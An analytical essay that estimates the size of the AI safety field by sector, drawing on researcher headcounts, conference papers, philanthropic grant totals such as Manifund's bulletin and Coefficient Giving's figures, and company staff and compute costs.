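The two values for S come from publication counts. ETO's latest figures put safety, broadly defined, at about 3% of AI papers. Strauss and colleagues studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which made up 12.5% of a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, though that set covers only 11 leading institutions. S is the parameter that people can measure best, but it is among those that matter least, and nobody has measured SL or the discount.

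The last two rows use a range that Vojta Kovařík gave in a comment on the post. Kovařík thought research could lose as little as 10% or as much as 98% of its usefulness when the researcher doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. The research would keep 90% of its usefulness in the first case and 2% in the second, a 45-fold difference.

SL also varies between subjects, so a single value for all of them is a crude average. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* gives "entirely subjective" scores for how much each area helps. It gives 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness (keeping a system reliable on data unlike its training data) and 3 to agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents). A commenter on Leech's post who worked on AI for radiology thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show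 how models work inside.

Verification is a harder case because it needs a precise specification. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us". That would put verification's SL near zero for now, but the commenter thought it could become useful once safety researchers worked out what to specify.

An estimate can also count the same doubt twice. Someone who thinks that unfocused research rarely helps could lower SL or raise the discount. Doing both for that reason, by halving SL to 0.05 and raising the discount to 90%, cuts the result from 243 to 61. Leech used the overlap parameters to account for whether people were actually trying to solve the problem, and admitted that this might not be the right approach.

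### Shlegeris's objection and Leech's answer

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that alignment probably needs very focused attention and that people with other goals will rarely help much with the core problems. He gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right on the relative contributions, but estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. His estimate would imply a discount well above 80%.

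As an illustration, if 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else did as much as another 47 dedicated researchers would have. Spreading that work over the 1,215 gives a discount of about 96%. Still, Shlegeris's estimate attributes 30% of the value to people outside the dedicated field, while most organisation lists give them almost no weight.

Shlegeris also argued against the model using Leech's own examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. But Leech had named two ideas from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were just things that had come up, and that if someone with a shallow knowledge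 of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. This is a fair point about the number of contributions, but it does little to show that the missing ones are as important as the two from 2019.

Leech accepted that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that could supply the weights. Leech also thought it worthwhile to split the control problem into parts, some of which outsiders might help with more than others, but the model already had a worrying number of adjustable parameters. Leech later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

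Other commenters questioned the argument's implications, even if it is sound. One said it would be odd to call animal welfare well covered because many academics study animals. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that most problems get indirect help of this kind, so this help lowers AI safety's priority only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. Leech replied that the absolute amount matters too, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them. These objections concern how a donor should rank causes and don't affect the split by sector, which depends on who does relevant work and how much that work is worth.

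In that split, which sector comes first depends on the discount. Adding 243 people to the universities in the 2025 technical table would raise their share from 23% to 45%, ahead of the nonprofits at 30%. Adding only the 47 implied by Shlegeris's estimate would raise it to 28%, behind the nonprofits at 39%. The two shares would be equal at a discount of about 90%. This calculation combines a 2020 estimate of academics with a 2025 list, so it probably understates the number of academics.

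It also adds unlabelled work only for universities. The radiology commenter argued that every large company trying to deploy machine learning struggles with robustness and has strong commercial reasons to improve it. Leech agreed that industry was more significant, although the AI Index, an annual report on the field, suggested that companies published only about a tenth as much AI research as academics. Applying the model to that published research would add only about 24 people to the company total after the discount. Companies' unpublished research could be much larger, and Leech asked for information on its size.

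### Conference papers with no link to a safety organisation

Leech expected universities to do more safety research over time and possibly outdo the dedicated field. McAleese, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, also suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* recommended turning the best ideas from online forums into papers, because academics mostly read papers.

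The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 conference study, which searched for safety papers linked to known safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the study could examine had one, or 16%. If the search missed a tenth of the linked papers, which is roughly the study's estimate for affiliations, the true figure would be about 17%. The number of linked papers grew greatly, but most of the growth in safety papers was in those without a link.

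This is good evidence that a list of safety organisations misses most of the people who publish safety papers at these conferences. Universities may not have written all of the other 804 papers, because a paper from a company that isn't on the study's list would also show no link. The unlinked share of all safety research is probably below 84%, because the study leaves out the reports and blog posts that many safety organisations prefer.

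We can also learn little about the academics in Leech's model from these 954 papers, because the study's classifier had already labelled them all as safety research. It would probably have put research on noisy sensor data with no mention of advanced AI in another class, so the value of SL remains as uncertain as before.

The count also does not show how relevant the 804 papers are. The study does not score relevance to existential risk, because its researchers found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes contradicted each other. They acknowledge that some papers may be on narrow topics with only a vague connection to realistic risks. A reader who applies Shlegeris's argument to these papers could accept the 84% figure and still think that the linked papers contain most of the valuable work.

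Citations could provide a partial test. The study suggests checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. If they often build on methods from independent papers, the heaviest discounts would be hard to defend. If they rarely do, the outside work may be irrelevant, or the safety organisations may not have read it, as the natural language processing researchers complained.

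## Adding up philanthropic grants

Many funders publish their grants and recipients, and their giving has grown. Farquhar's total for the whole field in 2016 was $6.56 million, and by 2025 the largest funder was committing about that much every week.

To build a tally, a researcher downloads funders' grant lists, keeps the grants that count as AI safety and adds them up by year. McAleese did this with a short program for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which includes data up to 2024. *Trace*, a database from the nonprofit grantmaking platform Manifund, covers far more. It draws on over 20 sources, including funders' lists, American tax filings and statements by recipients. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders when it launched in August 2026.

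### Four decisions

Anyone adding up grants first has to decide which ones count. McAleese included only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk. The Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on pandemics, so McAleese had to estimate how many of its 2023 grants concerned AI, and put the share at about two thirds. An AI system does most of this sorting for *Trace*, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong.

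The total also depends on whether it counts commitments (money promised) or disbursements (money paid out). McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The company behind the fund went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. McAleese left out grants made after 1 August, but warned that some of the earlier ones might not have been paid.

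Estimates also need a rule for assigning multi-year grants to individual years. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. McAleese's chart counts all of it in 2021, but spread evenly it would be $2.2 million a year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes the large swings in Open Philanthropy's annual totals to grants like this.

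Funders often give money to other funders. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund then made its own grants, so adding the two funders' grants together counts some dollars twice. McAleese subtracted the payments between the two from Open Philanthropy's total. This is the right correction for a split by sector, because the records of the fund's own grants show who did the work.

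Pooled funds make philanthropic grants harder to add up. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with donations from Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and other philanthropists. A tally that lists the fund alongside Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn could count the same money twice. Classifying the fund as company money would credit companies with the philanthropists' share.

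### Adding up Manifund's bulletin

The most complete recent list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. It gives each funder's AI safety donations for 2025 and expected donations for 2026, excluding its donations to other causes.

| Funder | 2025, $ millions | Expected 2026, $ millions | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's plan |
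| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
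| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left by the Long-Term Future Fund, which it replaced |
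| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The grants total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 figure and 54% of the 2026 figure, so an error in its row affects the totals more than errors in most of the other rows combined.

Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, but doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much. BlueDot Impact gets much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so all $11 million of its 2026 grants could be counted twice. AISTOF had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund by 1 November. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first Lightcone Commons round and also seems to be counted twice. These overlaps add up to at most $16 million, or under 1% of the 2026 total, which supports Manifund's expectation.

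The overlap could be larger. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is also paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone round. It's unclear whether Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes any of this money. If it includes all of it, the repeats come to about $50 million, which is still less than 3%.

Checking one year at a time can miss some double counting. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for the next three years, and BlueDot began making grants at scale in 2026. Each year's total may be free of double counting, but adding the two together would count any of that money BlueDot regranted in 2026 twice.

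The guesses are a much bigger problem than the overlaps. Seven rows rest on estimates, targets, pledges or private information: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and GTR. Together they account for $720 million, or 39% of the 2026 total. Manifund gives two different figures for AISTOF, $40 million in the bulletin and $25 million in *Trace*.

More cautious figures exist for five of these rows. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising just over $130 million in relevant grants, and Astralis had raised $60 million by August. Using these two figures, *Trace*'s figure for AISTOF, and the 2025 figures for Longview and Macroscopic lowers the 2026 total by $385 million, to about $1.47 billion.

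The table also has gaps. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute isn't included, but made $7.1 million in grants in 2025. The 2025 column omits some actual giving and the 2026 column includes a lot of planned giving, so the real increase is probably smaller than the threefold one shown.

### Coefficient Giving's several totals

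Anyone looking up how much Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025 can find at least four answers.

| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $157 million | Technical AI safety, by the funder's own account |
| $324.3 million | Public grant list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund |
| $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, by the funder's own account |
| $409.3 million | Public grant lists of that fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund |

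Manifund's table uses the highest of these figures. The second fund adds $85 million, but some of that may be for other catastrophic risks or for effective altruism in general. That figure is also unstable, since changes to the public list cut it from $97 million in two weeks. If the table used the funder's own figure of $351 million instead, Manifund's total for 2025 would be $508 million.

The $351 million comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It covers three kinds of work and doesn't mention policy, yet it exceeds the total of the public grant list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Some fieldbuilding grants may be in the other fund, but the public list is probably also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, while the fund's list has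 189 grants of every kind for that year.

The gap is wider for 2026. By October, the two public lists included $287 million in grants for the year, but the funder says it committed $352 million to AI in August alone. Manifund found that the lists were missing three of the grants announced that year, totalling about $240 million. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The lists are therefore a poor guide to the current year, though they may catch up later.

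Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024, on the same basis as the $351 million. McAleese counted only $46 million in the grant database for 2023. Some of the difference is growth, but much of it is probably scope, because the funder's own figure for technical safety in 2024 was also $46 million. The other $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding, and a count of research funding would leave out much of that. McAleese's count wasn't limited to technical work, though, since the 2023 examples include general support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and a grant to a training programme.

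Coefficient Giving's forecasts of its giving have been unreliable. In March 2026, its CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion, nearly three times the 2025 figure.

That $1 billion for AI is also hard to reconcile with the organisation's total. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. The remaining $1 billion would have to cover AI, farm animal welfare, economic growth and more than $150 million for biosecurity. Perhaps the $2 billion is money paid out while the AI figure is money promised, or perhaps both figures are heavily rounded.

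### Spreading commitments over time

Two of Coefficient Giving's recent grants show how much a total can depend on whether it counts money promised or money spent. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control. The next table assumes that the Redwood grant is exactly $70 million and that both grants start on 1 September 2026 and pay out evenly.

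| $ millions | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, when committed | 68.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.0 |
| Redwood, when committed | 70.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Epoch AI, spread | 7.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 15.1 | 68.0 |
| Redwood, spread | 11.7 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Both, spread | 19.2 | 57.7 | 46.0 | 15.1 | 138.0 |

Counting the grants in the year they are committed gives a total of $138 million for 2026, seven times the $19 million that would pay for work in that year. Both methods give the same total over the whole period. The choice between them matters less when a funder commits similar amounts every year, but it matters a lot when commitments are growing quickly.

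The same adjustment can be applied roughly to Coefficient Giving's total. If it pays half of each year's commitments that year and half the next, its commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 become spending of about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. If it pays in equal parts over three years, the 2026 figure is $506 million. The average length of its grants isn't public, but its AI safety spending in 2026 is probably well below $1 billion.

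Even after a funder pays out a grant, the recipient may not spend it for a while. A new organisation such as Resolution has to hire people before it can spend $160 million. Recipients' annual accounts would be better evidence of when the work happens, but they appear a year or more afterwards.

### How much pays for research, and in which sectors

Not every AI safety grant pays for research. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, an older version of its grant list, includes in one category research on safety and computational complexity at the University of Texas, $500,000 for a leadership training programme, and $240,597 for an initiative on export controls for AI chips. The titles of these grants show which ones fund research, but many other grants are for "general support", and their titles don't show this.

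Some detailed grant records still don't divide the money by purpose. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a three-year, $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit. The grant covers a bigger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team, but the record doesn't give an amount for each. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so research may well be the largest part. The announcement also appears to include the same $28.7 million, so anyone combining funders' lists with recipients' press releases has to match the entries to avoid counting grants twice.

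An estimate that leaves out all fieldbuilding grants would miss some research. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications mainly for things like training, but Open Philanthropy expects many of the grants to pay for some direct work too.

Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety is the best available starting point. Technical safety was 27% of the wider AI total in 2024 ($46 million of $168 million) and 45% in 2025 ($157 million of $351 million). Schmidt Sciences' $10 million for 2025 went to 27 research projects. The other funders in Manifund's table gave $147 million that year. If between 27% and 45% of that $147 million was for technical research, the 2025 total, including Coefficient Giving's $157 million and all of Schmidt Sciences' $10 million, is between $207 million and $233 million, or 37% to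 41% of the $566 million.

The real uncertainty is wider than that range. Some technical safety grants pay for fellowships, and the estimate leaves out the research that policy organisations do. There is also little reason to think that smaller funders divide their money as Coefficient Giving does.

As a rough check, dividing the estimate by the 390 technical FTEs at nonprofits and universities in McAleese's 2025 table gives $530,000 to $600,000 per person. That seems high, even allowing for computing costs, and is more than twice MIRI's budget per research fellow in 2016. Multi-year grants probably explain part of the high figure, because the money includes commitments for later years and the headcount doesn't. The headcount may also be too low.

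Nonprofits and other independent organisations seem to receive much more grant money than universities. Coefficient Giving names four large AI grants from 2026, totalling about $308 million. Three went to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI, and the fourth was $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. None went to an existing university or a frontier AI company. The funder chose which grants to publicise, so these four aren't a fair sample, but they make up almost a third of its expected AI giving for the year.

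Universities still depend heavily on these funders. McAleese thought Open Philanthropy and similar donors funded most of the academic groups known for AI safety. Universities could therefore receive a small share of grant money even though grants make up most of their safety budgets.

Individual grantees are hard to assign to a sector. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, including $5.65 million for 95 people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Someone living on such a grant may be between a company job and a nonprofit one, and may not be doing any research yet.

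Sorting grants by recipient can miss money for companies entirely. Coefficient Giving also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy work could affect. A compiler could easily count the whole amount as malaria funding. Manifund notes that these investments may reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

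Someone with a few days could improve on these estimates by looking up the sector and budget of each recipient of a year's 100 largest grants. The median Open Philanthropy safety grant in McAleese's data was $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants account for most of the money.

### Classifying the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which values the shares it holds or has rights to at $167 billion. The foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year.

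A tally of spending should include only the part of the $167 billion that the foundation has granted. McAleese likewise left a $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute out of the annual chart. The foundation's promise of $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" is little help with the tally because the foundation hasn't said how quickly it will pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

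The OpenAI Foundation's grants are mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) lists technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among the purposes of the 2025 grants, which is presumably why Manifund's table has zero for that year. In 2026 the foundation announced $50 million for community groups, arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026) and over $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

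AI resilience is closer to safety but still too broad. It includes independent testing of AI models and research on preventing safety problems, but the OpenAI Foundation also counts defences against natural disease outbreaks. By November it hadn't published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $250 million estimated by Manifund is for AI safety research.

The OpenAI Foundation's overall figures also mix promised and paid grants. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by December.

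The compiler has to decide whether to count the foundation's money as nonprofit or company money. The foundation is legally a nonprofit, and it controls a frontier AI company. But its wealth depends on that company's success, and it may fund people who test the company's models. A donor looking for independent money would reasonably want to know about these ties.

It is better to count the OpenAI Foundation as a nonprofit funder but list it on a separate line, so that readers can move it to companies if they prefer. Classifying every funder by the source of its wealth would go too far, because most of Coefficient Giving's money, which comes from a Facebook fortune, would then count as company funding. In Manifund's 2026 column, moving the OpenAI Foundation would raise the companies' share from zero to 13%. OpenAI's own gift to the Alignment Project would stay under companies either way.

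This decision could soon matter much more. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $370 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The amount would also rise and fall with the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models some of the recipients study.

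Gifts from Anthropic's staff will be harder to label by source than the OpenAI Foundation's, because many large donors give through advisers such as Longview. Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than its main funder in 2025, across all its causes. If a grant list names only the adviser, readers can't tell whether the money came from AI company shares.

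## Estimating spending by companies and governments

Companies and governments do much of their safety research with their own staff and computers, so little of that spending appears in lists of grants. Outsiders have to estimate it from headcounts or the few sums these organisations announce, and many of those sums also cover testing, policy or enforcement.

### Multiplying staff by cost

The usual formula for a company is:

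safety spending = safety staff × full cost per person + compute

The full cost of a person includes salary, benefits, office space and other overheads. Compute means computing power, which can cost an AI company more than its staff.

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese applied the first part of the formula to four companies and got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and there are other expenses too. To estimate the total, McAleese looked at the tax returns of two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood Research. MIRI's expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood's were 3.3 times, so McAleese settled on doubling the salary as a rule of thumb.

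| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Full cost per person | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m–15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m–20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m–32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m–5.5m |

These inputs date from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so the $32 million estimate is now outdated. The range was probably too narrow even then. The low ends of the four rows add up to about $12 million and the high ends to about $73 million. McAleese's range is narrower because, in the modelling tool, an overestimate for one company often offsets an underestimate for another. But the errors may well go in the same direction, since someone who defines safety staff too narrowly will undercount them at all four companies.

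McAleese estimated what the companies' teams would cost at a nonprofit such as Redwood, which isn't necessarily what the companies spent. McAleese thought this estimate was probably too low, because companies such as OpenAI are likely to spend far more on compute than nonprofits do.

Olson counted 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. At $600,000 per person, they would cost about $224 million a year, excluding compute. That is seven times McAleese's figure, partly because Olson appears to define safety staff more broadly. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the headcount and the cost per person.

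| Safety staff | At $400,000 each | At $600,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (McAleese's 2025 count, which omits xAI) | $34m | $51m | $85m |
| 187 (half of Olson's count) | $75m | $112m | $187m |
| 373 (Olson's count) | $149m | $224m | $373m |

The choice of headcount changes the total more than fourfold, while the choice of cost per person changes it two and a half times. The table includes a $1 million column because many AI companies pay staff partly in shares. Epoch AI includes share-based pay in its breakdown of AI companies' spending, but McAleese's formula starts from salary alone. If someone on Anthropic's median salary of $360,000 also received $360,000 in shares, the full cost would rise from $600,000 to $960,000.

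Adding compute separately would count it twice unless it is also removed from the cost per person, because McAleese's doubling covers "other expenses", which include compute as well as office space and travel. Adding only the 30% for taxes and benefits to a $360,000 salary gives $468,000 per person, or $175 million for 373 people. Spending before compute is probably between $175 million and $224 million if all 373 count and their salaries are about that high.

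Olson's count leaves out smaller companies and some large ones. The smaller safety firms in McAleese's 2025 table have 73 technical staff, who would cost about $22 million a year at the $300,000 per person McAleese used for Conjecture. Spending by Meta and the Chinese developers is harder to estimate, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that they do relatively little research of this kind. It lists companies' technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, up to May 2026. Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none. The first three companies account for 90% of the list. However, the list excludes unpublished work and may miss papers in Chinese.

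### Adding compute

The best recent evidence on compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute and gave a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

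Turning that percentage into money requires a figure for research spending. R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $19.5 billion a year if the second half is the same. Some of that went on salaries, and the split isn't clear. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The calculation therefore needs a guess at compute's share of R&D spending:

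annual safety compute = $19.5 billion × compute's share of R&D spending × 6%

| Compute's share of R&D spending | Anthropic's safety compute, per year |
|---|---|
| 25% | $290 million |
| 50% | $580 million |
| 90% | $1.05 billion |

Even the lowest of these is more than the estimated $224 million for safety staff at all four companies. If Anthropic had 100 safety staff, the middle figure would be $5.8 million of compute per person per year, nearly ten times the cost of employing each person. That seems high, but it isn't absurd for a company that trains very large models. A tally based only on staff may therefore miss most of what companies spend on safety.

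One week is a poor basis for an annual figure, however. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute. If a large training run then ends and total use falls to 60, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although safety researchers are using as much as before. A week during a large training run would instead understate safety's share for the year.

It is unclear whether Anthropic counted work that also improves the product, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the same compute, which could overlap with the 6% if AI agents did some of the safety research. The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate, though the company plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it and check measurements like these.

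There is no good reason to apply Anthropic's 6% to other companies. The most similar figure from OpenAI is for safety monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring requires about 20% more compute. Monitoring is part of running AI systems safely, and most of it isn't research. Treating the 20% as a research share would imply that OpenAI devotes over three times as much of its compute to safety research as Anthropic does, which the figures don't support.

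OpenAI's current 20% is also unrelated to its better-known promise of July 2023, to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would have been a shrinking part of its total compute as it bought more chips. An estimate should count the compute that safety researchers used rather than the compute they were promised.

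*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing jobs in a database, recording the chip-hours each job used and details such as the user, the model and the type of work. The company would then publish how much compute went to making AI more capable and how much to other things. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same records could give better figures for how much compute goes to safety.

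The proposal would be more useful for estimating safety research if it gave that research its own category and had a smaller error. Safety research now falls under "other things", along with serving customers, which is usually a far larger use of compute. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error would be about as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety.

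### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which is a safety budget. However, the institute does survey companies on the number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. It asks them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Complete answers would remove much of the uncertainty in the staff formula.

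Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a staff number. It reported "10+" people in its Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their size. The answers from these three companies show what they work on, but not how many people work on it.

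Share offerings are another possible source, because a company must publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. These accounts normally give research and development as one total, so a company can comply with the rules without stating how much went to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't require any minimum spending on safety.

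Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and listed ten main points. They include Anthropic's cash, its profits and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, which a company looking for investors has an obvious motive to do. The filing may still contain a safety figure, but a writer so interested in AI risk would probably have mentioned it.

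Even companies that wanted to publish a safety budget would have good reasons to be careful, because people would criticize a low figure and dispute what a high one included. Companies could avoid most of these problems by publishing staff numbers under the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's survey, along with the share of research compute those staff used.

### Company money for outside researchers

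Company grants to outsiders are easier to find because the companies announce them. The next table shows the main ones as annual amounts. It uses an assumed spending period of one to three years for each of OpenAI's and Mercor's grants because their announcements don't give a clear one.

| Funder | Amount | Annual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Compute "valued at $250 million" over five years | $50m |
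| Google DeepMind | $5m–15m a year | $5m–15m |
| OpenAI | $7.5m for the Alignment Project | $2.5m–7.5m |
| Mercor | $5m | $1.7m–5m |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced its pledge in October 2026. According to Manifund, the compute is for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia is giving access to its own products, so its cost could be well below $250 million. The value to researchers depends on what they would otherwise have bought. A university group that could never have afforded $1 million of computing time may find it very useful, but might have preferred half that amount in cash to hire two more researchers. Donated compute is therefore best listed separately from cash.

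Mercor's fund has the same problem on a smaller scale. Mercor connects AI developers with human experts, and its grants can pay for time with experts from its own platform, as well as for researchers' hours and computing costs. Some of the $5 million may therefore return to Mercor.

The figure for Google DeepMind is the least reliable in the table. The Future of Life Institute lists a fund that gives $5–15 million a year to academics, nonprofits and independent researchers, but its source is a third-party directory of grants, not an announcement by Google. Without that row, the total for the three cash funders falls from $9–28 million a year to $4–13 million.

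The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Several of these companies release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which lets anyone study the models in detail. This helps outside researchers, but its monetary value would be hard to estimate, and the companies also have commercial reasons for releasing the weights.

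Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000 per person. Even 1,000 recipients would add only about $1 million for each company, which is too little to matter much. Their staff also mentor fellows at MATS, but the staff formula already includes that time because the companies pay the mentors' salaries.

Company giving can also stop suddenly. The Frontier Model Forum announced its pooled fund in October 2023, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research that December. Manifund reports that the Forum's fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has named no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding down. A list of announcements would still include both programmes, though neither adds much to spending in 2026.

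### Government institutes

A government institute can have a large budget and spend little of it on research. Suppose an institute takes six months to devise a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, then runs the test on ten new models. Devising the test is research, but running it for the tenth time isn't. Writing technical standards and enforcing the law aren't research either, though they can do as much for safety as research does.

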